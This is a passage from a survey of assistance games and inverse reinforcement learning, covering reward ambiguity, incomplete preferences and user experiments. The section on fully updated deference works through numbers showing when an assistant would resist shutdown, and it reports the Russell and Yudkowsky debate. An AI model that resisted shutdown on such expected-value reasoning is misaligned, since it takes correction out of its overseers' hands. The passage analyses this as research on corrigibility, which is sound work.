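Ng and Russell's older ambiguity, in which a reward of zero fits any behaviour, is less troublesome because a learner can remove all of it that matters by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. Watching the woman in more kitchens, however, would not separate the two explanations of her coffee. An assistant that serves coffee loses 1 if the second explanation is true, while one that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 1/2 under either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that generalises this result: without assumptions about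 the planner, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest loss any policy could incur.

Simplicity doesn't favor the first explanation over its negative if it is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and reward function. The two pairs differ by only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd pairs are shorter than the sensible one. One such pair combines a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the woman actually does and 0 for anything else with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is barely longer than a description of her policy, and no pair that generates the policy can be much shorter than that. A sensible pair also has to record where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment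 they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. A pair that treats this effect as a bias has to include its exact size for each good.

The argument about minus signs is the stronger of the two. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is only a conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, because nobody can define "sensible" formally. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. But the argument about minus signs is enough by itself to support their conclusion that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, and can't get these from observation.

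An assistance game still needs a normative assumption, even though the assistant can ask questions. An answer is one more action, and a woman who always picks the worse option will say "coffee" when she wants tea. Her policy in the game is a rule from histories to actions, so the same argument applies to it. By definition, the game excludes the possibility that she prefers what she rejects, because solving it means finding the policies that maximise a reward she shares with the assistant. The normative assumption is therefore part of the game's model of the human.

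Interaction does help once the designer has assumed something about how her behaviour relates to her preferences. Suppose it is equally likely that she takes the grinder because she likes coffee and that she does so out of habit, though she would enjoy tea more. If both produce the same behaviour, watching her for a thousand mornings doesn't change the odds. Now suppose the designer assumes that she answers a direct question correctly nine times in ten. One answer of "tea" then gives tea a probability of 90%. This result depends entirely on the assumption about her answers, but that assumption is far more plausible than the assumption that she never acts from habit. Only an assistant that can ask questions can use it, and as Jeon and colleagues' model showed, the assistant doesn't need a second decision-maker to do so.

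Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, are more hopeful. Their research plan assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, because most people learn each other's and machines have learned other vague concepts, such as the visible difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people succeed at this, but they infer that people must share assumptions about rationality that they didn't learn by observing one another. A machine might learn those assumptions from human judgements about what people really want. Its designer would then be assuming that the judgements are mostly right, but people already assume this about each other.

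### A prior that leaves out the truth

The designer of an assistance game doesn't have to write down a reward function, but must still write down a prior over reward functions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) objects that this replaces the difficulty of specifying people's preferences with that of specifying rules for determining them, which someone must still hard-code and get right the first time. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied in the same article that writing a square-root algorithm is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conceded that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that anyone knows such a rule.

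No evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, as Carey's robot with the misplaced plus sign showed, and more data can increase confidence in a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the woman likes coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends, but the assistant considers only the hypotheses "coffee" and "tea". With $\beta = 1$, each choice again shifts the odds by a factor of $e$. After 52 weeks she has taken the grinder 260 times and the teapot 104 times, so the odds of coffee are $e^{156}$ to 1, which is more than $10^{67}$. On Saturday the assistant brings coffee and treats her protest as a slip. IRL has the same problem because it uses the same update.

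The problem of fully updated deference extends this worry to assistants that are still uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article from Yudkowsky's institute, explains the problem using a short list of candidate goals. Invented numbers make the steps easier to follow.

Suppose an assistant has narrowed what people want to two possible goals, each with probability 1/2. It achieves 1 if it pursues the right goal, 0 if it pursues the wrong one, and 0.5 if it divides its effort. Its programmers try to switch it off. Without the assistant, people would achieve 0.7, because they know their goal but are less capable. Shutdown is better than guessing, so the assistant should allow it. With ten possible goals, dividing its effort would achieve only 0.1, and the case for shutdown looks even stronger.

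But the assistant could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If the study reduces the value of the result by 0.1, this plan is worth 0.9, and the assistant resists shutdown. "The Off-Switch Game" had acknowledged a version of this problem. Arbital argues that the designer can't solve it by making the assistant believe that it has nothing more to learn from people. Shutdown is attractive only if what people do afterwards fits the true goal, and in that case their behaviour is evidence of the goal.

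Resistance does no obvious harm if one of the two candidates is right, since people get 0.9 instead of 0.7. But suppose there is a probability $q$ that neither is right, in which case resisting would be worth −10 to people. The expected value of resisting is then $0.9(1-q) - 10q$, which falls below 0.7 once $q$ exceeds about 1.8%. A designer who suspects that $q$ is higher than this should want the switch to work. The assistant can't reach this conclusion because it assigns zero probability to both candidates being wrong.

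Russell's main reply was that an assistant could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior excluded all the better ones, and no sensible designer would choose such a prior. He added that a small error might not matter. If the prior lacks the true function but contains one whose pursuit gives people 99.9% of the best possible result, they are still probably far better off than they would be on their own. Yudkowsky answered that the assistant needn't be certain to stop deferring. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting, and he expects that for any rule anyone can now state, its average estimate at that point will be far from human values. A rule that did work would make the off switch unnecessary, but still wouldn't make the assistant respect the switch. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether the assistant could end up with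 a wrong model of people that nothing can correct.

Russell's 99.9% is a claim about results, and a reward function can be close to the truth in every ordinary situation without producing such results. If it omits one thing that people care about, a powerful optimiser may sacrifice that thing entirely. Nobody has shown that the 99.9% holds for any particular prior. The objection therefore succeeds against the hope that uncertainty will protect people from a designer's mistakes, but it doesn't favour IRL. A reward learner that has finished its estimate and acts on it has no reason to defer, so the objection only removes an advantage that the assistance game seemed to have.

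Yudkowsky also doubts that a designer can install any such objective in a trained system. He argues that a designer can write a score for webcam images that look like paperclips, but nobody knows how to direct such a system at the actual paperclips that cause the images. Russell points out that the game-playing program AlphaZero combines old-fashioned search with training, and future systems may do the same. This dispute over how to build an agent with a chosen goal affects both IRL and assistance games.

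### A human who is still finding out

The 2016 game assumes that the human knows $\theta$ before she acts, but people often have to try things to find out whether they like them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* by Chan and colleagues drops this assumption. In its model, the assistant makes every choice about what the human tries, but only she sees the payoffs.

In this setting, it is easy to assist a human who already knows what each option is worth to her. If she requests the best option more often than any other, an assistant that always picks her most frequent request makes only finitely many mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same assistant can fail permanently if she is still learning what she prefers. Suppose coffee is always worth 0.5 to her, while an unfamiliar tea is worth 1 on four days in five and 0 on the fifth, when it is bitter. She tries the tea once,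 on a bitter day, and then always asks for coffee because her experience of tea averages 0. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it serves coffee from then on. She loses an average of 0.3 a day, and because tea is never served again, neither she nor the assistant learns that it is the better choice.

Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can avoid this if she most often requests whatever has been best on average so far. The assistant has to make her try each option again at ever longer intervals, and give her the most requested option on the other days. She then learns the true averages, and the share of days spent on experiments shrinks toward zero. An IRL learner that only watches can't run these experiments, and one that assumes she is already an expert would have no reason to.

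Their simulations had four options and 50 rounds. These were the changes in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated human learns | Assistant knows how she learns | Assistant thinks she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to the chance that they are best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
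| Favours options that might be good, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Imperfect training causes the loss in the last row of the middle column, since an assistant can always do what the human asks.

The human in the second row learns poorly alone, because she chooses bad options at a steady rate indefinitely. With help, she does nearly as well as the best learner does alone. She repeats an option if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't, so her choices give the assistant all her information, and the assistant can run an optimal strategy on her behalf. Chan and colleagues also prove that the assistant can do well only if her requests carry enough information. To pick the best of four options 90% of the time, the assistant needs at least 0.8 bits of information about which one is best.

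Both models, as originally defined, have trouble with an uninformed human, and a richer one-agent model fixes this. The game does add something in the case described in the second row. A person who knows that an assistant is watching has a reason to adopt a strategy that would serve her badly if she were alone, and a model that takes her way of learning as given can't show that she has this reason.

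In a retrospective on the project seven years later, Chan still thinks that it matters to model people who are learning, but he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and he now finds it obvious that informative behaviour helps. The paper trained its assistants by trial and error in simulation, which avoided the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm. He would have given up several of the theorems for one simple application with data from real people. He also reports that hardly anyone in AI safety built on the work. One follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), changes the task so that the assistant learns how people value different kinds of reward. Chan's criticism is fair, because the learners in the table are all short programs and no one knows which of them a real person resembles.

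### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

A reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equal or ranked. Some preferences don't work like this. Suppose a woman can't decide between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. If she is offered a small discount on the seaside week, she prefers it to the same week at full price, but she still can't decide between it and the mountains. If the two original holidays had been equal in value to her, the discount would have led her to choose the seaside week, so no assignment of single numbers fits her preferences.

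Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for a reward function. Spizzirri calls the assumption that a person has a utility function a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice", and gives assistance games as an example. IRL relies on the same assumption.

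Spizzirri also argues that values change their meaning as AI systems change the world. An assistant trained to obtain users' consent may become so close to them that they agree to things they would once have refused. The set of possible goals, $\Theta$, is fixed in advance and does not distinguish consent given before this closeness from consent that results from it. Spizzirri criticizes any specification that has stopped updating. An assistance game fits this description only in part, because the assistant's belief keeps changing while $\Theta$ and the model of the human stay fixed.

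People who compare outputs for a reward model usually have to pick one, even if the two are incomparable to them, and they may then pick differently on different days. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who does this will look irrational to the assistant. In the off-switch example, suppose that a woman never errs about options she can compare, but half the choices in her record are between options she can't compare, which she settles by tossing a coin. An assistant that counts half of those coin tosses as errors puts her error rate at 25%. If it is 90% confident in its plan, it stops waiting for her approval once its estimate of her error rate reaches 12%, so it goes ahead without her, although she would have judged this plan perfectly.

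A simple repair is to let her say she can't choose, and to represent her preferences with several functions at once. The seaside week might score 3 for rest and 1 for scenery, and the mountains 1 and 3. One option is better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. The discount might raise both seaside scores by 0.1, which makes that week better than before but still not comparable with the mountains.

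Spizzirri objects that such methods postpone the difficulty until the assistant acts, when it has to pick one option and so needs either weights or an arbitrary choice. An arbitrary choice seems acceptable here, since neither holiday goes against any preference she has. But a series of arbitrary choices can leave her worse off than when she started. The assistant might exchange the discounted seaside week for the mountains, and later the mountains for the seaside week at full price, with each exchange being between incomparable options. The assistant can prevent this by keeping track of the options it has given up and never accepting anything worse than one of them. This solves the logical problem but not Berlin's, since a person who gives up liberty for equality loses something even if no ranking was violated.

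Leike and colleagues instead reply that if any acceptable course of behaviour exists, some reward function has it as its optimum, for example one that gives reward only while the agent behaves acceptably. A reward function can therefore be a good instruction without accurately describing anyone's values. This defence works better for a reward model trained on people's judgements than for IRL or an assistance game, because in those two $\theta$ must also explain the human's actions.

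Benavoli and colleagues' other repair concerns shutdown. If obeying a shutdown order has only finite value, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh it. They therefore compare options first by whether the assistant obeys, and use the value of the task only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to this infinite difference in weight. The value of shutting down also has to depend on what the person has said, or the assistant would have a reason to cause or prevent the order. However, strict priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. If the assistant ranks plans by their probability of obedience, it will give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability from 99.9998% to 99.9999%. Designers would have to define deliberate evasion and limit the rule to it.

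Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go furthest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences fail to capture the content of human values and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They would align an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate. The proposal resembles Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's conjecture about outside norms, and the argument counts against IRL as much as against the two-player game. The earlier problems remain, because a system that has to learn the standards from what people say and do still needs assumptions about how their words and actions relate to the standards, and can't learn a standard that its designer has excluded.

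### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could also avoid these problems by not estimating a reward function. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose this in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", in which the assistant tries to increase the human's ability to control her surroundings. Empowerment measures how much her actions $A$ can determine the later state $S'$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

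where $I$ is the information, in bits, that her actions carry about the state they lead to, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose them. If her actions have certain results, this is simply the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Suppose that in the next two minutes the woman in the kitchen can have juice or cold milk, which is 1 bit. If the assistant boils the kettle, she can also have coffee or tea, which makes 2 bits. So it boils the kettle, without a prior over drinks or any theory of why she does what she does.

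Neither the sign-flipped planner nor a woman who can't rank the sea and the mountains is a problem for such an assistant. But it stops helping when the next step would reduce her options. Once the kettle has boiled, it leaves her to pour the coffee, even when she obviously wants some. In the pie example it would make the crust but never choose a filling. It also values all reachable states equally, so unlocking a cupboard of bleach counts as much as unlocking one of biscuits. The designer can correct this by deciding which states count as different and how far ahead to look, but those decisions again depend on what people care about.

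## Experiments with simulated users and with people

The arguments about shared premises don't settle how much a two-player model helps in tasks where those premises roughly hold. Researchers have compared such models with IRL in small experiments, mostly with simulated users. A simulated user follows a formula chosen by the experimenter, so these experiments show how well an assistant does if people behave according to the theory, and only experiments with people can test whether they do.

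### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their 2016 navigation experiment on a grid with several landmarks. A simulated human steers the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the steps, and the robot then acts alone from a random position. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of features that measure how close the square is to each landmark. The weights lie between −1 and 1, so some landmarks are worth approaching and others avoiding. Both players know where the landmarks are, but only the human knows the weights.

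The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole paths, so a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. In both conditions, the robot assumes that the human is a noisy expert. In one, she is an expert and goes straight to the best spot. In the other, she uses the teaching rule described earlier, which balances her own reward against how well the path represents her preferences.

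Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 landmarks. They measured the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights, the difference (KL divergence) between the paths predicted from the estimated and true rewards, and the distance between the two sets of rewards. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p-values below 0.0001. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, which they interpret as a sign that three weights are easier to teach.

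An F statistic this large means that the advantage was very consistent across reward functions, but it doesn't measure how much more reward was earned. All three measures concern the robot's estimate, and none includes the reward the human gives up while she demonstrates. The experiment therefore shows that the robot learns more from a teacher, but it isn't enough to show that the pair earns more in total. As in the office-supplies game, the robot ran the same IRL algorithm in both conditions, so all of the improvement came from the human.

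In a follow-up, the experimenters varied how reliable the robot expects the human to be. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path.

A choice among three landmarks shows the effect. Suppose landmark A is worth 3 to everyone and C is worth 0, while B is worth 1 to one person and 2 to another. With $\beta = 0$, the robot expects both people to visit B a third of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it expects the first to visit B 11% of the time and the second 26%. With $\beta = 5$, it expects both to visit B less than 1% of the time. Under the teaching rule, the human aims for the behaviour the robot would expect from someone with her preferences, and at $\beta = 5$ that target is almost the same for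 these two people. A designer may therefore have reason to set $\beta$ low even for a user who never errs, because the robot can then learn from her deliberate detours.

### Cooking with an expert or a teacher

The cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the human and the robot to cooperate throughout, whereas in the navigation task they never act together. With three ingredients and a varying number of possible recipes, the optimal policy pair always made the right dish, while an expert human with an IRL assistant failed up to half the time.

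With two recipes, the reason is easy to follow. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. A simulated expert starts with any ingredient her dish needs, choosing at random. If she wants soup, she therefore starts with bread or meat two times in three. Both are likelier from someone who wants a sandwich, with probability 1/2 each instead of 1/3. An assistant that began at even odds now gives soup a probability of only

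$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/2} = 0.4.$$

In the game's solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. Waiting would be a poor move if she were cooking alone, but here it is less likely to confuse the assistant than adding any useful ingredient.

Malik and colleagues then tested mismatched players by training four assistants, each for a different kind of human, and pairing each assistant with all four kinds. The results below show how often each pair made the right dish with four recipes and three ingredients. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

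| Simulated human | Assistant expects a perfect teacher | Expects a noisy teacher | Expects a perfect expert | Expects a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour affects the success rate far more than the assistant's expectations do. When the human teaches, an assistant that expects a perfect expert does as well as one that expects a teacher. Averaged over the four assistants, noise lowers the success rate by about 3 percentage points when the human teaches and by 29 when the human acts as an expert. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of human, including some who liked waiting for its own sake, and found the same overall pattern.

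Small differences in the table are not reliable. In the third row, the assistant that expects a perfect expert has the right model of the human, so no other assistant should do better on average. Yet it scored 70%, while the one that expects a perfect teacher scored 74%. This gap must come from chance or approximations in the solver.

Unlike real people, the simulated teacher in these tests also knows exactly what the assistant believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its simulated human has to infer what the robot believes from the robot's actions. She uses a particle filter, which keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief, gives more weight to guesses that would explain its latest action, and replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones. In cooking and navigation tasks, each repeated ten times,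 the new method gave the robot more accurate beliefs about the human's preferences than three earlier methods did. It also earned the most reward in the larger cooking problems, which had up to ten recipes and six ingredients.

The comparison is flawed because the simulated human changes with the method under test. If the method calculates the value of joint actions, she uses those values to choose her own actions. Otherwise, she ignores the robot's actions. The experiment therefore compares human–robot pairs, and some of the new method's advantage may come from its more cooperative simulated user.

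Li and colleagues also varied the human's own reliability, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ she acted too randomly for the robot to learn her preferences. At 1, 5 and 10, her estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. But the robot ended up with a better estimate of her preferences at 5 than at 10. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people are less good at teaching. Their model gives no reason to expect this, since a more rational human should be better at choosing informative actions when those are valuable. In the four-recipe game that Fisac and colleagues solved, success rose steadily with reliability. Li and colleagues used an approximate method and only ten runs per setting, so the drop at 10 may have nothing to do with rationality.

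All these simulated teachers teach because the formula that sets their behavior makes them teach. The experiments can show that a solver is weak or an assistant is fragile, but they give no evidence that a person would wait instead of reaching for the bread.

### Showing and doing

In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Their model of a teacher starts with an observer who uses Bayesian IRL to assign a probability to each reward function $R$ after seeing a path $j$. The teacher then favours paths that lead the observer to the right answer:

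$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most informative paths. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with a teacher who uses examples to teach the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, but a learner who saw the first would probably think the concept was the number 2.

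The main experiment recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded two for missing data. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the participant 2 points, which makes $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions. The experimenters told everyone which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own route. The experimenters told the other group that they would also receive the points earned by a second person, who would watch their route and then cross a different grid. Each point was worth two cents.

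People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it went out of their way to step on several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between safe tiles. The teaching model predicts all these behaviours. The variety of coloured tiles in a route, measured as entropy, averaged 0.50 for showing and 0.39 for doing. A model of efficient planning fitted the "doing" routes better, and the teaching model fitted the "showing" routes better, even when the planning model was allowed any amount of randomness.

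A simpler experiment, with 59 participants, had three possible goals and no coloured tiles. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal which one it was, but people who were showing the goal still took the less ambiguous route more often than people who were just doing the task, an average of 1.82 times out of 3 compared with 1.05.

These results are strong evidence against the demonstration-by-expert assumption when people know that a learner is watching and benefit from its success. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from showing than from doing, even though showing violates the algorithm's assumptions. The navigation experiment found the same pattern, but here real people provided the demonstrations.

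The design can't show how often people teach a household machine without being asked, because the experimenters told participants about the learner, paid them for its success and described it as a person. Participants also never saw what the learner did, so they couldn't adjust their teaching to its mistakes.

The participants could assume that the learner would see the same tiles as they did. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports a cooperative teaching game in which teacher and learner may perceive different things. This mismatch harmed verbal explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A designer who replaces demonstrations with instructions may therefore gain detail but lose some robustness, particularly if the assistant's sensors detect different things than a person's eyes do.

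### Which mistake is safer

An assistant can mistake people who are simply acting for people who are teaching, and vice versa. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human chooses between grass and pavement at random, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot assumes the human is pedagogic, so when it sees a literal human on the pavement, it concludes too confidently that grass is forbidden.

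Milli and Dragan prove that, in any common-payoff game, treating a teacher as an expert is never the worse of the two mistakes. Let $U$ be the payoff that the two players share, with a first subscript for the human (literal or pedagogic) and a second for the assistant (literal or pragmatic). Then

$$U_{\text{lit, prag}} \le U_{\text{lit, lit}} \le U_{\text{ped, lit}} \le U_{\text{ped, prag}}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, the literal assistant is a best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic assistant can't do better with her. Second, the proof defines the pedagogic human as doing at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does, so she need not teach perfectly. Third, the pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal assistant can't do better with her.

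The theorem compares the two mistakes, but a designer also needs to know how common pedagogic and literal users are. In the block game with a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, a pragmatic assistant gains as much with a pedagogic user as it loses with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than half of users are pedagogic. With a prior of 0.01, about 98% of users would have to be pedagogic.

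Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Each assistant started with the eight reward functions equally likely, observed a person's route and guessed the most likely function. The models of human behaviour used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched these demonstrations.

As the theorem predicts, the literal assistant was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pragmatic assistant was with people who weren't. But the literal assistant was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when people were teaching. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that literal interpretation is better for teachers, but the pragmatic assistant showed no advantage in the situation it was designed for, even with a model tuned to the same data. When Milli and Dragan replaced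 the people with simulated teachers, the pragmatic assistant was more accurate, so its failure with people comes from a difference between real teachers and the model of them.

Part of that difference may be that some of the people asked to teach didn't do so. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. In a simulated population where only 70% of the supposed teachers teach, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy falls by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changes.

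Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person switches between the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. An even mixture fitted the group as a whole best, and the pragmatic assistant was 97% accurate in simulations that used it. Accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real participant. Variation between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average departure from the model did.

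Neither mixture fully explains the result, because a pragmatic assistant with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other, unknown differences between people and the model. They consider these differences the best reason to prefer the literal assistant, which performed better despite them.

### When a better prediction gives a worse inference

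The mixture fitted the demonstrations much better than either pure model, but giving the pragmatic assistant this better model of people did not make it more accurate on the real demonstrations. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example to explain how this can happen.

Suppose an assistant has a record of nine first moves. Coffee drinkers took the grinder twice and the kettle once, and tea drinkers took the kettle twice and the teapot four times. Two models describe this behaviour.

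| | Grinder | Kettle | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinker, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tea drinker, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Tea drinker, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the record exactly and gives it four times the probability that model 2 does. But the assistant has to infer the drink from the move, and only the kettle leaves any doubt. Starting from even odds, model 1 leaves the probability of tea at 1/2 after the kettle, while model 2 raises it to 2/3. The kettle appears three times in the record, twice with tea. Model 1 therefore gives the three correct answers a joint probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$, and model 2 gives them $1/3 \times (2/3)^2 = 0.148$, so the worse predictor makes the better inference. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but 2 is correct.)

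The example relies on a poor prior. Six of the nine moves came from tea drinkers, but the assistant starts at even odds. If it started with a probability of 2/3 for tea, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. Model 2 scores better in the original example because its error happens to offset the error in the prior.

That can't be the full explanation for the tile experiment, where even odds over the eight reward functions were probably appropriate. But when every available model is imperfect, prediction and inference can come apart even with a good prior. For an action $x$, Bayes' rule gives

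$$P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) = P(\theta \mid x)\,P(x).$$

With the prior held fixed, a model can fit behaviour better and raise the left-hand side just by predicting which actions are common whatever the goal. This raises $P(x)$ but doesn't help the assistant tell one goal from another. For example, a model that learned how much people wander on a grid would fit their routes better but wouldn't be any better at identifying the safe colours. Designers could optimise the model directly for accurate inferences, but Milli and Dragan warn that this is a harder optimisation problem.

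### Control over repeated attempts

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds to these findings by arguing that a pragmatic assistant gives the human more control over the outcome, whatever she intends. The tile experiment can't test this claim, because participants submitted a route without seeing any response and so had no chance to correct a mistake.

A repeated version of the block game shows how much being able to correct a mistake could matter. Suppose a literal human wants the same shape every time, repeats an opening that works and changes one that fails. The assistant starts each game with a probability of 0.2 for the low shape. A pragmatic assistant fails at most once, when someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side. Over $n$ games, the pair earns $2n - 0.8$ on average. With a literal assistant, a person who wants the low shape never gets it, and the pair averages $1.6n$.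 The literal assistant does better in a single game, the two are level after two, and the pragmatic assistant is ahead from the third onwards. If the prior for the low shape is 0.01, the pragmatic assistant doesn't get ahead until the fiftieth game.

This makes the reply plausible for a machine that someone uses every day, but less so for a single important decision. The calculation also assumes that people notice which opening failed and change it. Lazarski and Fisac's results come from calculations with model humans, and their paper doesn't test the claim about control with real people.

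### People working with an assistant

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people played a complete assistance game. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one trained on the game's solution and the other on IRL. The game had three ingredients and two rounds, and the robot moved first in each round. Participants did four tasks with each robot, with two, three, four and five possible recipes.

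Across all the tasks, the game-trained robot had only a marginal advantage ($p = 0.08$). It was clearly more successful with five recipes, and the two robots did about equally well with two, three or four. Nine of the twelve participants found the game-trained robot easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch. This gave participants some of the knowledge of the assistant's plan that the theory assumes they have, but it may also have influenced their ratings, and buyers of a real product might not get such an explanation. Each success rate for a given robot and number of recipes is based on 12 attempts. Ten participants were men and ten had a technical background. The main text's description of the study as "very preliminary" is more accurate than the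 appendix's claim of strong evidence for the game-trained robot.

Many participants said that they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with both. If most people did this, they were teaching the IRL robot too, and the advantage with five recipes came from the other robot's pragmatic interpretation. The tile experiment found no such advantage. The tasks may explain the difference, since a person with three ingredients and two moves has few ways to depart from the model, whereas a route across a grid allows many. The pilot therefore doesn't show how well pragmatic interpretation would work in longer tasks, such as the Minecraft tasks in *AssistanceZero*.

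Designers could train the teachers instead of making assistants better at interpreting untrained ones. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be preferable if people find them easier to teach. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tested training with novices who taught a robot a motor skill through only eight demonstrations. The training guidance came from machine teaching, a method that calculates which examples would best train a particular learner. The robot's learning improved by 89% on the skill participants had practised teaching and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen during training. The improvement on unseen skills suggests that participants learned something general about teaching instead of memorising good examples.

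This supports Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' suggestion that solutions to the game could help train people. It also implies that untrained novices' demonstrations are much worse than the best available, so an untrained user may get less than the payoff of an optimal policy pair. Since the experiment concerns the human's side, it is not evidence for preferring a pragmatic assistant to a literal one.

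The robot itself can provide the guidance. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a four-phase user study of this approach. Participants first choose, without guidance, the ten successful demonstrations they think will help the robot most. Later, they teach while the robot guides them, and the researchers record how long this takes and how many attempts fail. Participants also choose demonstrations for a similar task that they have never taught with the robot's guidance, and the researchers train the robot on these. Good results on that task would show that people had learned from the robot how to teach it, which a model that fixes the human's behaviour in advance can't represent.

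## Assistants trained at scale and language models

In the experiments described so far, the assistant had only a handful of recipes or landmarks to consider, so it could keep a probability for each. A Minecraft player, however, might want to build any of an enormous number of houses. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, then tested it with real players.

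### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which holds air or one of nine other block types. The human sees a blueprint of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the human does. Both can move around, place blocks and break them. The reward is 1 for an action that brings the structure one step closer to the blueprint and -1 for an action that takes it one step further away. The blueprints come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, some of which were reserved for testing.

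Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the human has marked it out, but it needs to know much more about the goal to add the final decorations.

The researchers began with a fixed human policy that imitated recorded players, so the assistant faced a fixed-human POMDP. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The PPO assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it contributed nothing when only the human could see it.

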